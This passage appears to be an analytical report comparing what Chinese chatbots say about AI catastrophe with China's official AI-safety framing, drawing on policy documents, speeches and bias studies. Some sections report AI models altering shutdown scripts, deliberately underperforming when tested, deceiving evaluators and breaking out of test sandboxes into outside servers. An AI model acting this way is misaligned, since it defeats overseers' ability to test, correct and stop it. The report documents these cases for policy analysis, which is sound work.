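# What Chinese chatbots say about AI catastrophe, and how it compares with the Chinese government's account of AI safety

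## What is being compared, and what would count as influence?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language, using a large language model, a system trained on a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Chinese companies now make some of the strongest of these models, and their users ask all kinds of questions, including whether AI could wipe out humanity. The Chinese government has published its own account of the dangers of AI, and the vocabulary, priorities and remedies in that account make up its official framing.

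It is hard to establish whether the chatbots' answers follow the official framing, because they can match it for reasons unrelated to the government. Researchers have also published a great deal on how Chinese models handle Tiananmen, Taiwan and Party leaders, but only a little, all of it recent, on what the models say about AI risk. Findings about Tiananmen can't be assumed to apply to answers about human extinction.

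### The risks in question

Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. For example, AI systems far more capable than people might pursue some goal at humanity's expense until nobody is left. Catastrophic risk is the wider class of very large harms, including ones that humanity would survive. A terrorist group could use AI to design a pathogen that kills millions, for instance. Loss of control (失控, *shikong*) means that AI systems act in ways that people can no longer direct, correct or stop. An example would be an AI program that copies itself onto servers its operators cannot reach and keeps working after they try to shut it down.

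The terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. The runaway program might only run up a large bill, and an engineered pathogen could kill everyone while people kept full control of the AI that designed it. So a chatbot can talk freely about loss of control without saying anything about extinction.

### The companies and their models

"Chinese chatbots" come from many developers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. Six of the Chinese developers matter most here.

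DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, made world news in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In September 2026 it replaced its earlier flagship with V4.1-Flash, its current model (DeepSeek, 2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce group that makes the Qwen models, is also based in Hangzhou. Xinhua, the state news agency, reports in *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) that users have made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined.

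Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on 3 December 2026, at a level the best proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run it outside the developer's own service.) Zhipu, also in Beijing and known abroad as Z.ai, makes GLM. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark.

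MiniMax, in Shanghai, leans towards video, images and sound. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) describes its July video model, H3. Baidu, the Beijing search company that makes Ernie, was an early leader in the Chinese market but is less prominent in the model rankings of late 2026. The American models usually used for comparison are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

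### Where an answer can be shaped

The text a user reads comes from several layers, which different people control. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) separates these layers in a way that suits the Chinese case.

The bottom layer is pretraining, in which the model learns from a large amount of text, much of it copied from the web. A government can influence this layer without speaking to a developer, by publishing a lot. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long overlaps with two kinds of state-coordinated writing: newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and articles from a Party study app. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents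 that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so blocking those sites would miss most of them. State media can also make up a large share of web data in small languages such as Uyghur, where *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found the share was 17.8%.

The developer then uses post-training to shape how the model answers, for instance by showing it good replies and rewarding the kind that human raters prefer. Lin argues that post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, and that pretraining was never neutral, so people are wrong to picture post-training, as they often do, as a removable mask over a neutral model.

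The third layer is the system prompt, hidden instructions that the product places before the user's question. A company can rewrite it quickly without changing the model. Many products also fetch web pages and add them to the model's input at this point, which gives state media a second way to influence the answers.

Finally, a filter separate from the model may block or replace its answers. Lin reports that in DeepSeek's official app, filters on the server interrupt or overwrite replies on politically sensitive topics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested answers about Taiwan, reports that sensitive prompts to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max produced error codes instead of answers, and attributes the errors to a filter that blocked the prompts before the model received them.

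This is why an open-weight model can answer differently in the official Chinese app and on a server abroad. The foreign host runs the model without the app's system prompt and filter, and may add its own. The effects of pretraining and post-training remain because they are in the weights. Private individuals rarely host the largest models, which need a lot of storage. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, puts the requirement for Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression.

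A host can also retrain a model. Lin describes groups that trained R1 on factual answers to questions it had been refusing, which cut the refusals and left its reasoning ability intact. Whether the result is still a "Chinese model" is partly a matter of definition. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, similarly note that it is unclear how a US order of October 2026 restricting DeepSeek in federal procurement applies to models that others have adapted from DeepSeek's.

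Companies also swap the models behind their services. Since 14 September 2026 DeepSeek has sent requests for V4-Pro to V4.1-Flash instead. A researcher who noted only the name in the request would have recorded the wrong model.

### Three ways to agree with a government

The state stake is what a government gains or loses from what a chatbot tells its users about AI risk, and the corporate stake is what the developer gains or loses. Both stakes can favour the same answer. A reassuring one might suit a ministry that wants people to adopt AI and a company that wants customers. The companies need those customers. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅, put the combined annualised revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at only about $2 billion. But having a motive to influence a chatbot's answers does not show that anyone acted on it.

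A model's answer could match the official framing for several reasons. The developer may have trained the model to give that answer because of legal duties, for commercial reasons or out of conviction. The model may have learned it from pretraining text that the state wrote or shaped, without anyone at the company intending it. Or the match may be coincidental, because the model and the government both drew on the same sources, such as international research on AI safety.

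The useful test is whether the answer would have been different if the state had behaved differently, which is true of an absorbed line but not a coincidental one. A trained-in line counts as state influence only if the state's rules or wishes led the developer to train it in, and showing that takes evidence from outside the model. Developers who already share an official outlook could train it in without anyone asking them to. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, that technology and policy circles in Chinese cities are closely intertwined and perhaps hold more coherent views as a result.

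The three explanations predict different things, at least roughly:

| Test | Trained in | Absorbed | Coincidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the model before and after post-training | The line appears or hardens afterwards | The line is there before | The line is there before |
| Ask in Chinese and in English | Depends on which languages the developer trained | Stronger in Chinese | Much the same in both |
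| Ask a US model in Chinese | Weak or missing | Present | Present, and in English too |
| Remove state-written text from pretraining | The line stays | The line fades | The line stays |

Outsiders can seldom run the last test, because pretraining a large model again costs too much. Waight and colleagues did the reverse, adding Chinese documents to Llama 2, an open-weight model from the US company Meta that had been trained on little Chinese text. They gave separate copies additional pretraining on one of three sets of documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, and ordinary web text. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. All three sets made the answers more favourable, but the scripted news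 had the largest effect, and that difference separates the state's influence from the general tone of Chinese writing. Llama 2 is small and old, and nobody outside the companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

The same researchers then asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, political questions in both languages. Nine raters saw the answers in unlabelled pairs and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. On questions not about China, their choices split about evenly. OpenAI had no evident reason to train this pattern in, so absorption is the better explanation.

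*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high. When the questions were in Chinese, R1 gave about 1.5 times as many answers with a propaganda slant as o3-mini-high did, but there was no such gap in English. The American model also showed some slant in Chinese. The slant the two models share seems to have been absorbed from Chinese training text, while R1's excess could come from post-training or from training on more Chinese text.

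A second study helps choose between them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at 99 heavily censored topics and found that R1's written reasoning nearly always contained more of the relevant keywords than its final answer. If a model mentions a subject in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer, it has the information, so gaps in the pretraining text do not explain the omission.

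*R1dacted* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It tested V3, the general-purpose DeepSeek model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that tended to trigger censorship in R1. V3 censored about 13% of them. The gap probably overstates the difference between the two models, because the prompts were chosen for triggering censorship in R1, but it is hard to explain by pretraining alone. These experiments show that both routes into a model exist, but because they all concern politics, they don't show whether either route carries a message about AI risk.

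### A worked example

Someone might open a Chinese chatbot's official app, ask in Chinese whether AI could end humanity, and read that the risk is "manageable if development and security are balanced".

The second half of that sentence follows a Chinese policy formula that economic development and *anquan* (安全, which covers both safety and security) must be planned together, with neither given up for the other. Few people asked about extinction would come up with that pairing by chance, so it is reasonable to infer that the model has learned from policy texts or from writing based on them.

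"Manageable" is much weaker evidence. It might stand for *kekong* (可控, "controllable"), a standard term in Chinese AI policy that can mean human control of AI, political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology. It might equally reflect a common opinion. Tse mentions a survey, taken after ChatGPT came out, in which the Chinese public thought that highly capable AI could pose an existential risk but still wanted it developed because they considered the risk largely controllable. A model could learn that view from what ordinary people write, though they also read state media, which may have shaped their opinions.

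The sentence is only weak evidence that the developer put the formula there. In an invented example, a model deliberately trained in the official line would use the formula in 60 of 100 Chinese answers, and a model that had merely absorbed it would use it in 50. Seeing the formula once would then multiply the odds of deliberate training by 60/50, or 1.2. Someone who thought deliberate training was 50% likely would move to about 55%.

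If the figures in English were 40 and 5, seeing the phrase once would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the same person's estimate from 50% to about 89%. The choice of test therefore matters far more than how official the phrase sounds.

Other checks are easy to run. Asking the same question a hundred times shows whether a chatbot uses the formula regularly or only by chance. If Claude or GPT uses it just as often when asked in Chinese, absorption from shared web text is enough to explain it. If the formula disappears when a foreign host runs the same weights without the app's system prompt, the wording probably came from the app.

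Even if a chatbot's stock phrase were proven to come from official sources, that would not establish how large a risk the chatbot describes. Calling AI risk "manageable if" some condition is met implies that the risk exists and that managing it depends on the condition. A model could use the phrase and still put the chance of extinction at one in ten when asked for a number.

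## What do China's governance documents say about AI risk?

The formula "development and security" predates its use in AI policy. In April 2014 Xi Jinping, China's leader, told the first meeting of the Party's new National Security Commission that development is the foundation of security and security a condition of development. He was introducing the "overall national security outlook", a doctrine that treats the economy, culture, technology and society as security matters, along with armies and borders. In 2017 he told the Party congress that planning development and security together (统筹发展和安全, *tongchou fazhan he anquan*) was a major principle of Party rule, and in 2020 the Central Committee put the phrase into its guidance for the next five-year plan. Officials writing about AI adopted the formula, often using the variant 发展和安全并重, which gives the two "equal weight".

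### What the formula asks for, and what *anquan* covers

As an instruction to officials, the formula mainly rules out extremes. Suppose a regulator has to decide whether banks may let AI agents (programs that carry out tasks as well as answering questions) move money. The regulator can't refuse permanently on the grounds that accidents are possible, and can't approve the idea without safeguards, but can choose anything in between. In an interview carried by 华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes the aim as a "dynamic balance" in which officials tighten the safeguards when an innovation turns out to be risky and loosen them when it doesn't.

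Development and security are not quite equal in practice. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes China's main catalogue of AI risks. The latest edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), gives the two equal weight, but in the same sentence makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It calls preventing risk the "starting point and end goal", which sounds just as important but is harder to act on. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) judged that China was weighing development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

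The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so English translations can mislead. The word appears in both TC260's Chinese name and the Framework's Chinese title, but the committee's own translations use "Cybersecurity" in the name and "Safety" in the title. TC260's list of AI *anquan* risks includes models that invent facts, models that deceive their testers, and foreign export controls that could cut off the supply of chips. English speakers would call deceptive models a safety problem, but they probably wouldn't call export controls one.

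If a chatbot tells an English-speaking user that AI needs "a balance of development and safety", the advice sounds like common sense that any model might offer. In Chinese, the same answer can be the Party formula word for word. A user who asks in Chinese about AI *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, may be asking about extinction and get a reply about data leaks.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative

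Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China then sent it to the United Nations, which circulated it as *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a short preamble and eleven points. The preamble calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and for AI that is "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Most of those adjectives were still in use three years later, when a state media report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), described AI as developing in a "safe, reliable and controllable" direction (安全、可靠、可控).

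In the first of the eleven points, China calls for a "people-centered approach", in which AI should increase human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change, "on the premise of ensuring social security". "Security" here is again *anquan*, so the phrase means a secure society, not pensions. The second point is about sovereignty. Companies that supply AI abroad should obey local law, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". In the third, on developing "AI for good", China asks governments to stop terrorists and criminal gangs from misusing AI. It also asks major countries in particular to be prudent with military uses.

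In the fourth point, China says that all countries, whatever their "social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI, and that the technology should be available on open-source terms. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, "technological monopolies" and "unilateral coercive measures". China names nobody here, but it fairly clearly means the United States, which had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China the day before Xi spoke.

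The fifth point, the most technical, is that governments should test AI systems according to their level of risk and manage them by tier and category, so that riskier uses get stricter treatment. Points six to eight cover privacy and data, discrimination, and ethics reviews. The ninth recommends wide participation and a "gradual approach", and the tenth recommends using AI itself to prevent AI risks. In the last point, China asks that developing countries get a greater voice and help closing the gap in their AI capacity, and supports talks "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI.

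The text mentions human control once, among the technical requests in its fifth point. It asks developers to make their systems more explainable and their data more accurate, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It doesn't explain how that control might fail or what a developer should do if it did. It never mentions extinction, catastrophe or loss of control. The closest phrases are "unpredictable risks" and a remark that AI governance "bears on the future of humanity".

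These omissions don't show that Beijing rejected the idea, because two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement of the first international AI safety summit. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the signatories acknowledged potential catastrophic harm from misuse or loss of control. Perhaps Chinese diplomats wrote the Initiative for an audience that cared more about getting AI than about losing control of it.

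### The 2025 Action Plan

In July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China followed the Initiative with a longer list of tasks, the Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of the Plan's thirteen points concern spreading AI: computing infrastructure, data, open-source communities, use by public bodies, and help for poorer countries. One point, on safety governance, calls for timely risk assessments, tiered management, testing, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. It expands on the fifth point of the Initiative. None of the Plan's headings concerns AI escaping human control.

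Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Party's Politburo on AI that April, warned at the conference of loss of control through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems, which then do the same. Fourteen months after the conference, the idea was in the preface of the Safety Framework.

China also used the conference to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization. Later that year, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* described the organization's timeline, leadership and structure as still unclear. By September 2026, TC260 was listing it as an "authoritative" platform through which countries should align their AI rules.

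### Three versions of the Safety Framework

TC260 has published a version of the AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Framework classifies AI risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures, and gives advice to developers, operators and users. It has no legal force, but Wen calls it a ruler that regulators can measure a company against. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the regulator to keep its influence without rushing out new binding rules. Parts of the Framework may still become binding. Within four months of the first version, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out, and Sheehan and Singer expect such guidance to turn into binding standards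 much faster in China than in the United States.

TC260 wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) to implement the Initiative, according to the framework's introduction. The framework already went further than the Initiative on loss of control, but treated it as a distant and rather philosophical matter. It listed "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. It described a hypothetical AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to "seize control from humans". None of the framework's four governing principles mentioned loss of control.

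In 2025 the drafters added a fifth principle, on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control. China Daily presented this as the significant shift from version 1.0. It quoted Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who had argued on the regulator's website that the core aim was now to keep the technology under human control. Wang's list of what the Framework protects includes national security, social stability and "the long-term survival of humanity".

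Version 2.0 also contained more practical remedies. Sheehan and Singer describe an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI, the first of which is that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority". The suggested countermeasures include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that the Framework also calls for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic AI risks.

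The 2026 version treats part of the danger as already present, whereas the first version was about the future. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI "has already shown" a self-accelerating trend (自加速态势), as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what humans can foresee and control. The fifth principle now asks for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This is nearly word for word what Xi said in a speech that July, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), and TC260 evidently adopted his wording within two months.

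Version 3.0 also treats as engineering problems some behaviour that was classed as an ethical risk in 2024. Its list of ordinary model defects starts with inventing facts and includes taking system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceiving evaluators and hiding real abilities. A box in the text cites industry reports that some models altered or disabled shutdown scripts so that they could finish a task, others detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, and a few broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their test scores. Version 3.0 still puts loss of human control over AI in a separate class of "derivative" risks to society, and says only that it "may even" happen.

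In the first principle of version 3.0, TC260 promises timely measures against risks to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展), as well as to the public's rights, the public interest and national security. The equivalent list in 2024 did not include human survival and development. The new item is the closest the Framework's principles come to mentioning extinction, and they contain no estimate of how likely it is.

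The word for loss of control, 失控, has several meanings in these texts. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from a security research centre at a Beijing university, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. It offers two senses, one in which a thing stops working as its rules or users intend, and one in which people lose control of it. TC260 uses the word even more loosely. In version 3.0, it can describe one robot going wrong in a warehouse fleet. Version 2.0 warns of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that terrorists might obtain it. When 失控 appears in a chatbot's answer, it could have any of these meanings.

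Two other features of the Framework might affect how chatbots describe the risk. It grades an AI system by how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how widely they use it, so a model that helps run a power grid could get a higher risk grade than a more capable one that writes poems. Since 2025 the Framework has also covered the dangers of open-weight models, which Chinese companies release in large numbers. Version 3.0 criticizes both open and closed models, which suits these companies because it doesn't single out the kind they release. Users can remove the safeguards from an open model, and its developer can't fix every copy. Outsiders can't check the safeguards on a closed model, because the company designs them alone.

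Version 2.0 of the Framework covers nearly thirty risks, and it is hard to tell from the list how much the drafters worry about any one of them. Sheehan and Singer note that the desire to control politically sensitive content, not concern about AI escaping human control, has driven China's binding rules so far. But they think the Framework is mainly for domestic readers, and TC260 launched version 2.0 at China's cybersecurity week rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later. The domestic audience makes the Framework better evidence of official thinking than a diplomatic text would be.

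Version 2.0 of the Framework lists Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, in its acknowledgements. If Qwen's answers resemble the Framework, Alibaba's experts may have helped write the passages in question. In that case, the company would have influenced the state as well as the other way round.

### Where Chinese and US documents agree

If a phrase appears in both Chinese and American documents, a chatbot's use of it is poor evidence that the chatbot follows Beijing. To find where the two countries agree, Siddiqui and colleagues collected 44 documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, from governments, companies and a few other bodies. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and labelled 430 passages by risk or governance approach. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled their differences by discussion. They called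 the overlap strong if most or all of the material concurred, moderate if there were also key differences, and weak if most of it pointed to different understandings or emphases. The team did not formally measure how consistently different people applied the labels.

The overlap was strong on two risks: AI systems that work unreliably, and users who know too little about the systems they deal with. It was also strong on two approaches, using AI to improve safety and bringing officials, companies and academics together. The researchers found moderate overlap on most of the rest:

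- **Risks:** lack of robustness, bias, systems that nobody can explain, weak cybersecurity, and dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons.
- **Governance:** model evaluations, adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its faults), outside audits, licensing or registration, and watermarks on AI-generated content.

Among the risks, only privacy came out as weak.

Even where Chinese and American documents moderately agree about a risk, the underlying concerns can be quite different. A Chinese state think-tank tested models for hazardous chemicals under "content security", a category that also includes gambling and pornography. It was concerned with whether the model would produce forbidden text, while the US government was concerned with whether AI would make a weapon easier to build than it already was with the internet. The researchers found some Chinese concern about AI that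 copies itself or evades human oversight, but "undeniably" far more discussion of it in the American documents.

That last finding is probably out of date, because both governments' language has changed since the study. The researchers gathered their documents five months before the first version of the Framework, and they deliberately left out international declarations. The Chinese sample also mixes state and company writing, with companies supplying 115 of its 241 passages, while the American sample is mostly federal, with 161 of its 189 passages coming from the executive branch. The American sample relies heavily on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded.

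### Markers of the official framing

Transparency, reliability and testing are poor markers because both countries' documents mention them often. The features in the table recur in the Chinese texts and are more useful. The last column gives a rough judgement of how informative each feature would be if it appeared in a chatbot's answer to whether AI could wipe out humanity.

Neither the Initiative nor the principles of Framework 3.0 contains a probability of disaster or a proposal to pause AI development, so a chatbot that offers either is adding to the official account.

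| Kind | Marker | How much it tells |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | Development and security planned together, or given equal weight (统筹发展和安全, 发展和安全并重) | A lot in Chinese, less in English, where "innovation and safety" could come from anywhere |
| Phrase | "Safe, reliable and controllable" as a set (安全、可靠、可控) | Some, if the whole set appears |
| Phrase | AI "always under human control" | Little, because people everywhere say similar things |
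| Priority | Every country's equal right to develop AI, and a greater voice for developing countries | A lot, because it has little to do with extinction |
| Priority | Export controls, technology monopolies or exclusive blocs as AI dangers | A lot |
| Priority | National sovereignty and social order among the things AI threatens | Some |
| Remedy | Managing AI by risk category and tier (分类分级) | Some |
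| Remedy | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response while development continues | Some, more if in the order used in Framework 3.0 |
| Remedy | Governance through the United Nations | Little alone, a lot alongside the World AI Cooperation Organization |

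## How do Chinese officials talk about extinction and loss of control?

Chinese officials and state bodies spoke about AI risk in different ways in 2026. Xi Jinping called for measures against loss of control, and when TC260 rewrote its Safety Framework in September, it borrowed his wording from July. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson complained of "fearmongering", and the minister of state security wrote about AI without mentioning extinction. In November, the Party's theory journal printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. A chatbot could repeat any of these statements and agree with at least one official source.

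### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi spoke at the World AI Conference on 17 July, his first appearance there in person, and Xinhua published the full text of his speech. His fullest remarks on AI had previously come from Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of those. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think-tank, makes this point in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, DigiChina's collection of specialists' comments.

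In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) offered four "observations" and put risk second, after openness and innovation. He asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险), to set up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to ensure that AI is "always under human control". In the same paragraph he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a standard Chinese complaint about American export controls. Near the end he mentioned control again in a single clause, on the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not mention extinction, catastrophe or human survival.

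Roughly, inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, and secondary risks come from its effects on society. The Safety Framework divides risks in much the same way and puts human loss of control over AI in the second class. Xi's two adjectives therefore cover loss of control without singling it out, and he names it only in the later clause.

That clause is missing from *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the English summary that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs posted the same afternoon. The summary keeps almost all of the paragraph on risk, including the demand for human control. The ministry probably wasn't retreating from the clause, since it cut the whole paragraph containing it, along with a good deal of other rhetoric about steam engines and the history of AI. Still, people who read only the summary, or models trained on copies of it, would learn that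 AI must stay under human control without learning that Xi had also named loss of control as a danger.

Arcesati calls the clause Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the idea at a Politburo session in January, but about future technologies in general. She is unsure whether he means misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. The word "inherent" might indicate a worry about flaws in how developers design models. But the day before the speech, the Party's theory journal published an essay that leaned towards a wider idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power as machines do more of the thinking. People could lose that kind of control even if every machine followed its instructions exactly.

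Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, pays more attention to where in his speech Xi raised AI safety. She writes that Chinese leaders used to leave the subject to the end of their speeches or mention it only as a formality. Xi had also discussed it at some length at a science conference a few days earlier. Lu sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift", which she attributes to the progress of Chinese models. While they lagged, officials could treat the safety of the most capable models as a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, China needs to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

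Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. These measures would be better evidence of what the leadership fears than one clause in a speech, particularly if models were tested for deception or attempts to escape as well as forbidden content.

### An American failure

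A week after the speech, the website of *Qiushi* (求是), the Party's theory journal, published a commentary that described loss of control far more concretely. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"; 钟言, 2026) discusses an accident that OpenAI had just disclosed. Two of OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a cybersecurity test, reached the internet and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because they had inferred that the site might hold material about the test. 钟言 compares the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

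The commentary then retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI has no malice, but it uses up more and more of the world's materials, land and energy until the Earth is a dead rock covered in paperclips. This standard illustration of misalignment appeared on a Party website. 钟言 also quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton on a 10 to 20% chance that AI gets completely out of control, and gives the AI scientist Yann LeCun's reply that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. 钟言 agrees with Hinton at least that the risk is real.

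But the commentary rejects any refusal to develop or use AI. It blames American policy for letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety, and cites the OpenAI accident as proof. It also criticizes the EU's strict regulation for holding back innovation. Blaming American policy became harder in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, as Reuters reported in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a story that The Straits Times carried.

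Official texts give no probability of disaster of their own, but a Party outlet printed Hinton's estimate in this commentary, so a chatbot that quotes it is not breaking a taboo. The commentary describes the 10 to 20% as the chance of complete loss of control, while the US senator Bernie Sanders, quoting the same figure at a panel that spring, called it the chance that AI "wipes out humanity".

### Who said "fearmongering", and about what

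On 8 September the American news site Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The *Global Times*, a nationalistic state newspaper, passed the story on. *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig, 2026) translates the version that Guangming Online, another state outlet, carried on 10 September. Its headline includes the phrase "Doomsday Warning", and the text includes the researchers' caveat that AI did not yet pose an imminent high-level threat. Chinese readers could therefore learn about the extinction warnings from the state press.

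The tone changed after 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. The next day, a *Global Times* editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". When asked about Amodei's essay at the Foreign Ministry's regular press conference on 14 September, the spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

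Guo did not say that AI could never cause human extinction, but people soon applied the word to the whole subject. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) presents the word as Beijing's answer to a week of American fears about AI destroying humanity.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think-tank, and his co-author Zhuang (2026) read the official reaction more narrowly in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* They find that it was overwhelmingly about how Amodei and others talk about China, and barely touched the idea of slowing down. They also point out that in June and July, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and over 1,000 employees of AI companies had raised the possibility of a deliberate slowdown. The Chinese press gave those statements some coverage, but officials didn't respond. The comparison supports their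 reading, but a long essay by a famous chief executive would have attracted more attention anyway.

Outside government, Sheehan and Zhuang found more scepticism than rejection. Many Chinese commentators doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown could work. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told Sheehan and Zhuang in conversation that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

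So a chatbot that calls American proposals for a slowdown a pretext for containing China is repeating the official Chinese line of September 2026, but it goes further than Guo did if it also dismisses extinction risk itself as fearmongering.

### The security minister's list

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) describes the essay's purpose as carrying out the new five-year plan's reforms of the national security system. Chen's essay was probably not a reply to Amodei's, which had appeared only the day before.

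Thorbecke reports that Chen's first concern was social stability, which he thought deepfakes, influence operations and large-scale "cognitive warfare" could damage. His second was cyberthreats that make it easier to steal sensitive and personal information. He did not mention human extinction. Reuters adds that he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to the computer systems that China's essential services depend on.

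The dangers Chen ranked highest involve hostile people using AI that does what they want. That is a natural list for the head of an intelligence service, and it doesn't reveal his views on runaway AI. China's regulators had meanwhile grouped loss of control with ordinary faults. Their guidelines on AI agents, issued in May, list "operational loss of control" beside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities, and leave the final decision over an agent's autonomous choices with its user.

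### *Qiushi* on human survival

The strongest statement of the year came on 16 November, when *Qiushi* put an essay from its latest issue online. Its author, 青原 (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, whose name reads Qing Yuan in the Latin alphabet, discusses the practical challenges of governing AI globally. One sentence contains three claims:

- Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束).
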